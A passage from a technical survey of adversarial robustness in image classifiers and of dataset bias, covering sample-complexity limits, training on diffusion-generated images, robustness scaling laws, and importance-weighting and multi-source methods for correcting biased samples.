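The gap is small here because it grows only with √d. With 100 million coordinates and σ = 50, the learner needs slightly more than 100 examples before the attacker stops winning, while one example is still enough for standard accuracy. A photograph with 150,528 pixel values is much closer to the first case. The model is good evidence that a gap can exist for every learner, but little evidence of how large the gap is for photographs.

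The lower limit also depends on the distribution. In a second model, each coordinate is either 1 or −1 and matches the label slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for standard accuracy. A linear classifier needs many more for robustness, but a learner that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Without an attacker, the two models are about equally easy to learn, but robust learning takes about √d times as many examples in the first as in the second.

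### Experiments with more real images

MNIST's handwritten digits resemble the second model because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with a fixed thresholding step, the network needed far fewer training digits to become robust. With this step, even ordinary training came close to the best robustness at the time against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

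They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a collection of house numbers), with equal numbers of images from each class. For each subset size and attack strength, they kept the best result over several network sizes and training attacks. Reaching a given accuracy always took significantly more images with an attack than without one. On SVHN, the largest of the three, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy.

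The shortage was most obvious on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network fitted its 50,000 training images almost perfectly, even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and only 47% under attack. The network's robustness therefore generalized poorly to new images, even though the network was large enough to be robust on the ones it had seen.

Evidence from much larger datasets concerns robustness to plainly visible changes with no size limit, such as geometric masks, blur and artistic styles. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The share of correctly classified images that a change could make a model misclassify fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. Across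 the full range of dataset sizes, their fitted line falls only from 36% to 23%.

A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of 13.4 points. The effects of model size and data quantity are hard to separate, because the models trained on more data were usually larger. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2, was trained on a curated collection, and models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close to matching it but did not.

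### Training on a substitute distribution

Collecting more real images is expensive, so researchers have tried training on generated ones. Generated images come from a substitute distribution, so a classifier that is robust on them may not be robust on real images. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on how much the classifier's robustness can differ between the two distributions.

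They measure a classifier's robustness on a distribution D by the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels wrongly, written Rob(f, D). An input that is already misclassified counts as zero. If the real distribution D and the substitute D̃ have the same proportion of each class, then for every classifier f

$$\left|\mathrm{Rob}(f,D)-\mathrm{Rob}(f,\tilde D)\right| \;\le\; \sum_y P(y)\,W(D_y,\tilde D_y)$$

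The right-hand side is the Wasserstein distance between real and substitute images of the same class, averaged over the classes. If a classifier's average distance to an error is 0.05 on generated images and the right-hand side is 0.02, its average on real images is between 0.03 and 0.07.

The proof pairs each real image with a generated image of the same class so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a real image to its nearest error is at most the distance to its partner plus the distance from the partner to the partner's nearest error. Averaging over all pairs gives one side of the bound, and swapping the two distributions gives the other.

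No better bound holds for every classifier and every substitute distribution, because moving each real image slightly towards its nearest error gives a substitute on which the average robustness is lower by exactly the distance moved.

The theorem limits average distance, but the usual benchmark is robust accuracy at a fixed ε. If every generated image is 0.0320 from its nearest error, robust accuracy on generated images is 100% at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or about 0.0314. If the real distribution is only 0.001 away, every real image could be 0.0310 from its nearest error, and robust accuracy on real images would be zero.

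The theorem also applies when the substitute is the training sample. If the class proportions match, a network's average robustness on its training images can exceed its robustness on the true distribution by at most the distance between the sample and that distribution. More data tighten this guarantee by reducing the distance, which shrinks as n^(−1/k), where n is the number of training images and k is the intrinsic dimension of the data. This is very slow when k is in the dozens, so the guarantee is probably too loose to be useful for photographs.

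### Experiments with generated images

To test the idea directly, Sehwag and colleagues compared three generators, each trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. For each generator, they adversarially trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, on a million generated images and no real ones, then measured its robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images. DDPM is a diffusion model, and the other two are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

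| Training images | Robust accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|
| 50,000 real | 48.7% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 53.1% |
| 1 million from StyleGAN | 45.0% |
| 1 million from DiffBigGAN | 32.4% |

For training robust classifiers, a million images from the diffusion model DDPM were better than the real training set, while a million from the worst generator were much worse. FID, a common score for image quality, did not predict this order, since it ranks StyleGAN above DDPM even though DDPM's images were more useful for training.

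Mixing real and generated images worked better still. A larger network, WideResNet-34-10, reached a robust accuracy of 53.1% with real images alone and 60.6% with ten million DDPM images added. Adding StyleGAN images instead lowered it slightly, to 52.5%. Carmon and colleagues had reached 59.5% by adding 500,000 real images from outside CIFAR-10, so the DDPM images worked at least as well as a large extra collection of real ones.

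The gains varied between data sets. Robust accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.2% to 63.4% on the face photographs of CelebA, but only from 28.1% to 28.4% on a reduced-size ImageNet. The researchers generated just 400,000 images for ImageNet, a third as many as there were real ones, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so Sehwag and colleagues also used randomized smoothing, which gives a guarantee. The share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct, guaranteed label was 58.6% with real training images only, 63.8% with the 500,000 extra real images, and 66.2% with ten million generated ones.

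### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far adding generated images can improve robustness on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FID scores from 1.65 (the best) to 35.54. With few exceptions, training used each image only once.

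They then fitted formulas for the test loss, which combined errors on clean and attacked images. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of images and F for the FID score, one of them is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\eta}$$

The remaining letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. The third term is the minimum loss, which neither can reduce. Worse images raise this minimum and make each added image less useful. The formula predicted the losses for two generator settings that the researchers had left out of the fit, although it fitted the worst generator poorly.

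For the best generators, network size and the number of training images should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much computation, it is best to use a network about 9 times as large and 11 times as many images. For the worst generator, a separate fit gives a network about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images, because adding more poor images helps little.

The fitted formula predicts that a perfect image generator would reduce the loss more than any amount of extra computation with the present images. With the present images, which have an FID of 1.76, the predicted loss is 0.61 after 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and 0.56 with unlimited computation. With a perfect generator, it is 0.53 after 10²⁵ operations. A more flexible formula that Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted predicts nearly equal losses for the two options, 0.56 with the perfect generator and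 0.55 with unlimited computation, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Using these formulas to choose the network size and the amount of data, they trained a network with 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its training data included 300 million different generated images, mixed seven to one with real ones. Another of their networks, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7% robust accuracy, also above the previous record.

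### Where the record stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares robust networks under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. As of April 2026, the 73.71% network ranked first on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scores 44.04% on the same test.

The most robust model that Bunzel reports, at 75.28%, is the 73.71% network with an added component called MeanSparse. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers the score to 73.10%, so the modified network does not improve on the original.

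Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on real images and 50 million generated ones. It reached 95.76% standard accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The leaderboard did not list it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same approach reached 44.07%, compared with 42.66% for the best network on RobustBench.

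The leaderboard also allows a rough comparison of quantity with quality, because three of its entries use the same network design, WideResNet-28-10, and differ in their generated images.

| Year | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 million | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 2023 | 20 million, from a better diffusion model | 92.44% | 67.31% |

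A hundredfold increase in the number of images came with a gain of 2.7 points. The later entry used a fifth as many images and gained another 3.9 points. Other details of training also changed between the entries, so the difference can't be credited entirely to the images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) criticises the leaderboard because its entries differ in design, training budget and use of generated data all at once. It also cites work finding that training on very large generated datasets can make estimates of robustness too optimistic.

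### The predicted ceiling and the human trial

The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with a perfect generator and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. A prediction that far beyond the data could easily be wrong, so they looked for a separate reason to expect a ceiling.

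They showed three members of the research team the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. On average, the three labelled about 64% correctly. If they also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

People made errors because some attacks had changed what the picture showed. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of four judges (three people and the AI model GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of the wrong class, such as a horse that most judges took for something else. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

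This trial suggests that changes of up to 8/255 can alter the true class of about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. No amount of data can make a classifier correct on those images, except by chance. Without them, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and estimated human robust accuracy is 96.46%.

The agreement between the two 90% figures is weaker support than it looks. Three judges from the research team are a small and unusual group. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not people, so the trial doesn't measure how robust people are. An attack on a different network might produce different images, with a different share of invalid ones. Still, the judges recognised 1,902 images that the network got wrong, so invalid images leave a large gap unexplained.

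### Why generated images help at all

A generator trained on 50,000 images has no other source of information about the true distribution, yet its output is more useful for training than those images. This doesn't happen in the Gaussian model. Suppose a generator estimates θ by averaging the training examples and then produces a million new examples around that estimate. A learner that averages the million gets back the same estimate, including its errors. The lower limit of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every procedure that starts from n examples, including one that trains a generator.

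Neural networks leave more room for improvement, because they use their training images inefficiently. The CIFAR-10 network that was almost perfectly robust on its training images but only 47% robust on new ones had fitted details specific to the training images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe a related problem, robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images falls during training while the training loss keeps improving. They regard large sets of images generated by diffusion models as probably the most effective remedy so far. With so many images, a network is rarely trained on the same one twice, so it cannot fit the details of each and has to learn a rule that also works for images that lie between the real examples.

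Wu and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They trained a smaller vision transformer with different shares of generated images and tested it with a 40-step attack.

| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Standard accuracy also rose by 17 points, so this network had been overfitting by that measure too. Vision transformers have few built-in assumptions about images and are known to need a lot of data. Removing the last real images made almost no difference.

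The generator also adds assumptions. A diffusion model's design and training favour some ways of filling the space between examples over others. If the favoured ways suit real images, they act as extra knowledge about the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that such knowledge is one way around their lower limit, which applies to learners that must work for almost any θ. Huang, Chen and Lin found that the generated images don't contain all the useful information in a diffusion model. When they trained classifiers to match the model's internal features as well as to label its images, robust accuracy consistently improved further.

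Some of the benefit may come from the labels. DDPM produces images without labels, so Sehwag and colleagues labelled them with a separate classifier that was 99.0% accurate on the test set. That classifier was trained on the same 50,000 images but was far more accurate than a robust network, so training a robust network on its labels could improve that network's accuracy.

### Memorisation

Generated data help only if the generator produces new images. If it only reproduces its training images, a million generated images are the original 50,000 repeated about 20 times each. They are no closer to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance than the original sample, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing extra.

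Diffusion models have a built-in tendency to reproduce their training images, because a model gets the best possible score on its denoising task by steering every noisy image back to a training image. Chen and Slepčev show the effect with a diffusion model trained on 40 points from a circle. As sampling continued to lower noise levels, the generated points moved closer to the circle but also gathered around the 40 training points.

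Diffusion models work in practice because training usually stops before they memorise their training data. Chen and Slepčev summarise a result by Bonnaire and colleagues, who found that a model begins to produce good images at one point in training and begins to memorise at a later one. The first point hardly depends on the size of the training set, while the second comes later in proportion to it. If memorisation begins after 100,000 steps with 5,000 images, it should begin after about a million steps with 50,000. More real data therefore leaves a longer period in which the model produces good images without memorising.

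On CIFAR-10, training on generated images alone raised robust accuracy from 48.7% to 53.1%. Copies of the training set could hardly have done this, so the result is good evidence that the diffusion models had not simply memorised their training images. Memorisation is a greater risk when real images are scarce, because the useful period of training, before the model starts to memorise, is shorter. This is also when people most want to generate more images.

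### Limits that data do not remove

Even a learner that knows the true distribution exactly can have limited robustness. In the Gaussian model with d = 10,000, raising the noise to σ = 50 makes the two classes overlap. The best possible classifier, which knows θ, then misclassifies 2.3% of unperturbed inputs. An attacker with ε = 0.25 raises that error to 6.7%, and more data would change neither figure.

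Concentration of measure could impose a much stricter limit on robustness. It does so for the spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied, but images may not be concentrated in the same way.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar et al., 2019) estimated concentration from data. The method looks for the set of inputs that contains at least a given share of a data set, such as 1%, and has as few other inputs as possible within distance ε. A classifier whose errors formed that set would be the most robust one possible at that error rate. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method found sets with far fewer inputs nearby than the errors of the best trained networks have. Concentration therefore doesn't account for most of those networks' vulnerability. The method searches only simple shapes, such as unions of boxes or balls, but searching more complicated ones could only raise the estimate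 of the possible robustness. The main uncertainty is whether a set found on a finite sample does as well on the true distribution.

Their result shows only that a robust set of errors exists, and a learner may not be able to find a classifier with that set of errors. Javanmard and Mehrabi give a more constructive result in their work on adversarial robustness for latent models. They prove that a classifier can be nearly optimal in both standard and robust accuracy when a short hidden code of k numbers determines all d coordinates of the input.

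A linear model x = Wz shows why. Here z is a k-dimensional code, and the matrix W stretches every direction of the code by a factor of at least s. A classifier can recover z from x and ignore the part of any change that is perpendicular to the k-dimensional subspace containing the data. A change of length ε in x then moves the recovered code by at most ε/s, which is 0.05 when ε = 0.5 and s = 10. If each extra coordinate of x carries about as much information on the code as the others, s grows as √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so higher-dimensional inputs are safer. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, the noise fills all d dimensions, so there is no small subspace to project onto.

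This reply has limits too. If the attacker can change every pixel by ε, the length of the allowed change also grows as √d, which cancels the advantage of a larger d. The reply also requires the subspace to be known, which for photographs means estimating a curved manifold from a finite sample.

The attainable robustness also depends on features of the data distribution unrelated to its meaning. Ding and colleagues altered whole image datasets while keeping every picture recognisable, then retrained networks on them. Smoothing the MNIST digits made the networks less robust, and pushing the CIFAR-10 pixels towards their extreme values made them more robust, while standard accuracy changed much less. Zimmerli and colleagues list this sensitivity among the critical findings on robustness. The two models of Schmidt and colleagues suggest why it occurs, since a small change can't turn a black pixel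 white but can easily alter the balance among shades of grey.

Whether the same 50,000 pictures are enough for robustness can therefore depend on how their pixels are processed. Preprocessing is still not a defence, because an attacker can change the photograph before the system pushes its pixels to black or white. A pixel just below the midpoint then needs only a tiny change to come out white.

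## Dataset bias and what a biased sample can reveal

The results so far concern samples from the target distribution, or from generators trained on such samples. As a biased sample grows, it gets closer to the distribution it was drawn from rather than to the target. It can still reveal a lot about the target, but how much it reveals depends on what else people know about how it was collected.

### Biasing functions

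Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the source distribution and a stated target, so the same data can be biased for one purpose and not for another. Varoquaux (2024), in *When AIs must overcome the data*, concludes that no data set is unbiased in itself. For example, records of real driving contain very few accidents, so developers of self-driving cars sometimes add simulated driving. The mixture misrepresents ordinary driving but is better for training a car to handle dangerous situations.

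A *biasing function* ω gives the relative chance that an example of each kind enters the data set. It connects the two distributions as follows:

$$p_{\text{source}}(z) = \frac{\omega(z)}{\Omega}\,p_{\text{target}}(z)$$

Here z is an example with its label, and Ω is the average of ω over the target. Dividing by Ω makes the source probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example of photographs sorted by brightness, ω is 0.2 for dark scenes, 0.6 for medium ones and 1 for bright ones, so Ω is 0.6. Dark scenes make up 30% of the target, so they make up 0.2 × 0.3/0.6 = 10% of the source. Only the ratios between the values of ω matter, because doubling all of them also doubles Ω.

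A biasing function that varies but is positive everywhere distorts only the proportions of the sample. Where the function is zero, the sample contains no data from that region of the target distribution.

The biasing function may also depend on the label. Under covariate shift it depends only on the input x, so it cancels from the frequencies of the labels for a given input, which therefore stay the same:

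$$p_{\text{source}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\omega(x)\,p_{\text{target}}(x,y)}{\omega(x)\,p_{\text{target}}(x)} = p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)$$

When selection depends on the label, ω doesn't cancel. Varoquaux gives the example of models that predicted the length of hospital stays at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They learned only from completed stays, and only patients with mild cases had already gone home, so the predictions were consistently too short. Suppose half the patients with certain symptoms have long stays, and a short stay is four times as likely as a long one to be in the data. Then 80% of these patients in the data have short stays, and collecting more data the same way won't change that figure.

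Whether a bias counts as covariate shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. If a survey reaches too many university graduates, the result is covariate shift for a model that predicts income from age and education. If the model uses only age, the distribution of income at a given age changes too, because graduates earn more than other people of the same age.

### What the sample leaves undetermined

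Suppose that a target distribution contains three kinds of photograph, A, B and C, and that the collectors never photograph C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the target | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Relative collection rate | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of the sample | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Share after reweighting | 56% | 44% | 0% |

The reweighted shares are each kind's share of the sample divided by its collection rate, then rescaled to add up to 100%. This restores the correct ratio of A to B, 5 to 4, but C is still absent.

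Now suppose that the target is 33% A, 27% B and 40% C. The ratio of A to B is again 5 to 4, so the same collection rates produce exactly the same sample shares. No statistic of the sample can tell the two targets apart. The general argument has three premises:

1. The only information is a set of independent draws from the source distribution, possibly together with the biasing function.
2. The biasing function is zero on some region of the target.
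3. At least two possible targets have the same proportions outside that region, but differ in how much probability the region has or in what it contains.

The biasing function turns both targets into the same source, so each possible data set has the same probability under both. Any estimate computed from the data therefore has the same distribution whichever target is real. In the example, any estimate of C's share is wrong by at least 15 percentage points for one of the two targets, whether the sample has ten photographs or a million.

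*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that if a policy never chooses an action in some contexts, no amount of data from that policy can determine what the action would do there. Finding out requires either an assumption that links those contexts to others or an experiment that tries the action in them. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) likewise finds that extrapolating to unseen attributes requires assumptions that link them to observed ones.

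If the collection rates are also unknown, the sample does not determine even the ratio of A to B. A target with 83% A, 17% B and no C, sampled at equal rates, would produce the same sample.

The sample does reveal what photographs of A and B look like and, if selection within each kind is random, how their labels depend on the inputs. It can also set limits on what remains unknown. Suppose a classifier errs on 3% of the reweighted A and B photographs, and C makes up 10% of the target. Its error on the target is then at least 0.9 × 3% = 2.7%, if it is always right on C, and at most 12.7%, if it is always wrong on C. If C makes up 40%, the limits are 1.8% and 41.8%.

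Outside knowledge can help recover the target distribution from a biased sample. Known collection rates make it possible to calculate the true ratio of A to B. Another source that contains both B and C can show how common C is relative to B. A small random sample of the target, called a reference sample, can provide the same information directly. Among 100 reference photographs, about 10 would show C if its share were 10%, and about 40 if it were 40%. Structural assumptions, such as a known shape for the whole distribution, can rule out one of the two targets.

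If the rates in the table are actual probabilities, a count of the photographs the collectors passed over would determine C's share of the target, but not what C looks like. The collectors would keep 60% of the photographs they come across if C makes up 10% of the target, and 40% if C makes up 40%.

### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* uses known collection rates to correct the proportions. If L(z) is the loss of a classifier on an example, then

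$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[L(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(z)\,L(z)], \qquad w(z) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(z)}{p_{\text{source}}(z)} = \frac{\Omega}{\omega(z)}$$

Users rarely know Ω, so they weight each example by 1/ω(z) and divide by the sum of the weights. In the example above, each photograph of B counts four times as much as a photograph of A.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) states three conditions for this method in drug discovery, where safety rules can prevent researchers from ever observing the outcome for some proposed molecules:

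- The researchers know the probability of observation for each input, or can estimate it consistently.
- For a given input, observation doesn't depend on the outcome.
- Every input in the target has a positive probability of observation.

Each condition can fail. The records needed to estimate the probabilities may be missing, and the last condition fails wherever a safety rule makes observation impossible. The Covid-19 predictions violated the condition on outcomes. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) addresses violations caused by unrecorded factors. It assumes that selection would be independent of the outcome if the analyst could also account for these factors. A sensitivity analysis then examines how much the conclusions would change if they had more or less influence.

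Even when all the conditions hold, weighting can make estimates very noisy. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 photographs of A and B. The target ratio of A to B is still 5 to 4.

| Collection rate of B | Photographs of B, on average | Weight of B relative to A | Effective sample size |
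|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 167 | 4 | 643 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 10 | 333 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 100 | 40 |

At a collection rate of 0.01, eight photographs make up 44% of the reweighted distribution. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. If B's weight is capped at 10 instead of 100, B makes up only 7% of the weighted sample. A small positive collection rate is therefore not much better than a rate of zero unless the sample is very large.

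### Combining overlapping sources

Vardi (1985) developed a method for combining several samples with different biases, which can recover the whole target even if no single source covers it. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, extended it to training classifiers and other prediction models. Suppose that source k has a known biasing function ω_k and supplies a share λ_k of all the examples. The distribution of the pooled data is then

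$$p_{\text{pooled}}(z) = \left(\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,\omega_k(z)}{\Omega_k}\right) p_{\text{target}}(z)$$

The sum in brackets measures how over-represented an example is in the pool, so dividing by it recovers the target. The difficulty is that each Ω_k is an average over the unknown target. The method has four steps:

1. Pool all the samples and calculate the shares λ_k.
2. For any trial values of Ω_k, weight each example by one divided by the sum in brackets.
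3. Find the values that are consistent with their own weights, so that the average of ω_k over the weighted pool equals Ω_k for every source.
4. Train the model on the weighted pool.

Laforgue and Clémençon point out that finding consistent values amounts to minimizing a convex function, which standard software can do.

For example, suppose one source collects A, B and C at rates 1, 0.25 and 0, and supplies 500 photographs of A and 100 of B. Another source collects B and C at equal rates but never A, and supplies 400 photographs of B and 100 of C. The consistent values are Ω₁ = 0.6 and Ω₂ = 0.5.

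| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in the pool | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Weight of each photograph | 1.1 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Weighted total | 550 | 440 | 110 |
| Estimated share of the target | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The result is correct because B appears in both sources. The ratio of A to B is 5 to 4 in one source, and the ratio of B to C is 4 to 1 in the other.

The method has two key conditions. First, the sources must jointly cover the target, so that every kind of example has a positive collection rate in at least one source. Second, the sources must form a connected graph, where two sources are joined if the examples that both can collect have at least some minimum probability κ in the target. Every pair of sources must be linked, either directly or through a chain of other sources.

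In *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning*, Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel (2022) explain why coverage without overlap is not enough. If the second source in the example collected only C, the two sources would cover the target, but the data would not determine how much weight to give each source. A mixture of 10% from the first and 90% from the second would fit the data as well as the reverse.

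When the conditions hold, Laforgue and Clémençon prove that the error from having a finite sample shrinks at about the same rate, 1/√n, as with n unbiased examples. The guarantee weakens quickly as the overlap shrinks, however. If ω is either 0 or 1 for each kind of example, the chance that the equations have no unique solution is at most

$$K^2 e^{-2\lambda\kappa^2 n}$$

where K is the number of sources and λ is the smallest source's share of the data. With five equal sources and an overlap of κ = 0.1, about 2,000 examples bring this limit down to 1%. With an overlap of 0.01, it takes about 200,000.

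### Tests of the method

In one of Laforgue and Clémençon's experiments, models had to predict the length of a random vector with three normally distributed coordinates. The training data were an unbiased sample of 100 vectors and another 900 no longer than 0.8. Only about a tenth of the distribution is that short. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| | Linear regression | Kernel ridge regression | Support vector regression | Random forest |
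|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| All data, debiasing weights | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.044 | 0.118 |
| Unbiased examples only | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.030 | 0.131 |

The weights helped three of the four models. But linear regression did just as well with only the 100 unbiased vectors, and the weights made support vector regression worse. So the biased data were sometimes useless or harmful even after correction.

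The gains were smaller on real census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The training set had 9,900 middle-aged people and 100 people from the whole population. Logistic regression scored 78.7% with equal weights, 80.9% with debiasing weights, and 78.0% when trained on only the 100 people from the whole population. If age is one of the model's inputs, selecting people by age alone is covariate shift by definition, although Laforgue and Clémençon say it can't be, because education affects income differently in different age groups.

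The method requires known biasing functions, which seems a severe restriction. Laforgue and Clémençon argue that no method can have guarantees without some understanding of the bias. The argument about A, B and C implies the same. Clémençon and colleagues add that users need to know only which part of the population each source covers, not how large that part is.

They also prove that the error still shrinks at the 1/√n rate when the biasing functions are estimated, as long as each estimate is within a constant times 1/√n of the true function. This covers errors from estimating the functions with limited data, but not a wrong assumption about what causes the bias, because that error doesn't shrink as n grows.

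Images raise a further problem because two collections of photographs rarely share an image and so hardly overlap. Clémençon and colleagues therefore describe each image by a few features, such as its class or the colour of its border, and let the biasing functions depend only on those features. The sources can then overlap, but the correction works only if these features account for the bias.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 by creating five sources, each with four of the ten classes. In every source, two classes made up a share γ of the images and the other two made up the rest. A network trained with debiasing weights reached an average accuracy of 90.0% with γ = 0.001 and 91.0% with γ = 0.2, compared with 92.9% for the original training set. On CIFAR-100, the same increase in γ, and so in the overlap between sources, raised accuracy from 62.0% to 65.0%, compared with 69.8% for the original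 data.

This experiment shows how much the procedure can reduce accuracy when the overlap is small, though part of the loss may also come from sampling images with replacement, which left out some of the originals. It doesn't show that the method removes bias, because simply pooling the five sources would have given the same balance of classes as the test set.

Another experiment divided CIFAR-10 into eight equal sources by border colour. Accuracy was 54.9% when the sources' colours overlapped little and 80.4% when they overlapped more.

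### Learning from a reference sample

With a small reference sample, researchers can estimate the weights without knowing the collection rates. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, used such a sample to train an image generator on a large biased data set. Neither the sample nor the data set needed labels for the attribute that caused the bias.

They first trained a classifier to tell reference images from biased ones. If it gives an image x a probability c(x) of being a reference image, the weight is

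$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{bias}}}{n_{\text{ref}}}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

where n_bias and n_ref are the sizes of the two sets. With sets of equal size, an image with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4 and an image with c = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. Choi and colleagues then trained the generator on both sets, using these weights for the biased images and a weight of 1 for the reference images.

They tested the method on the face photographs of CelebA. The biased set was 90% women, and the reference set had equal numbers of women and men. Another classifier, 98% accurate on real faces, classified the generated faces by gender. Of 100 faces from the weighted generator, it classified 52 as women and 48 as men. A generator trained with equal weights produced 67% women.

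Weighting reduced the difference from the reference proportions by 49.3% on average, across reference sets ranging from a tenth of the size of the biased set to the same size. The reduction was 23.9% when the biased set was 80% women, and 32.5% when it was biased in both gender and hair colour. Image quality fell slightly. The biased data were essential, because a generator trained only on the reference images produced nothing recognizable.

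The method assumes that the biased and reference distributions have the same support. If the biased set had no men, there would be no images of men to weight more heavily, and the generator would have to learn what men look like from the reference set alone. Choi and colleagues report a milder form of this problem. Weighting balances the groups, but the generator learns the rarer group from fewer images, so its images of that group vary less in other features. Choi and colleagues also warn that the classifier used to judge gender may misjudge some generated faces.

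### Why small reference samples make weights unreliable

With few reference images, the classifier that estimates the weights tends to become overconfident. Kim, Na and colleagues found this in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) when they applied fixed weights of this kind to diffusion models. On a set of face photographs with 80% women and a reference set an eighth as large, more than 75% of the biased images got weights below 0.01, so training made almost no use of them.

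Kim and colleagues solve this problem using the noise that diffusion models already add to images during training. Noise brings the two distributions closer together and makes the ratio between them easier to estimate. They therefore train the classifier on images at every noise level, which gives a separate ratio w_t for each level t.

They also use the ratio to correct what the model learns. The direction that a diffusion model learns, in which probability rises fastest, is called the *score*. The score of the target differs from that of the biased source by a term that depends only on the ratio:

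$$\nabla \log p_{\text{target}}^{t}(x) = \nabla \log p_{\text{source}}^{t}(x) + \nabla \log w_t(x)$$

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with some classes made much rarer than others. The column headings give the size of the reference set as a share of the biased set. The values are FID scores against the full unbiased data set (lower is better).

| Training method | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
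| Reference images only | 16.47 | 11.56 | 10.77 | 5.19 |
| All images, equal weights | 12.99 | 10.75 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| Fixed weights | 15.79 | 11.45 | 8.19 | 4.28 |
| Ratios at every noise level | 11.51 | 8.08 | 5.59 | 4.06 |

With a reference set of 5% or 10%, fixed weights gave worse results than ignoring the bias. Kim and colleagues' method was best throughout, but nearly all its advantage came from correcting the score. With a 5% reference set, using the new ratios only as weights gave an FID of 13.27, while using only the score correction gave 11.62.

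*Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation* (2025) applies inverse weights to flow matching, another way of training a network to turn noise into images. Here the bias comes from the training method, which distorts the frequencies of images when it pairs them with noise. The paper proves that weighting by the inverse of this distortion removes it.

### Structural assumptions

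When no data source covers part of the target distribution, an assumption about the shape of the whole distribution can make it possible to estimate the missing part. The classic case is truncation, where values outside some set never enter the data and nobody knows how many there were. In 1897 Francis Galton studied the running times of American trotting horses, but the register included only horses that had covered a mile in two and a half minutes or less. He assumed that the times of all horses followed a normal distribution and estimated its mean and spread from the registered times.

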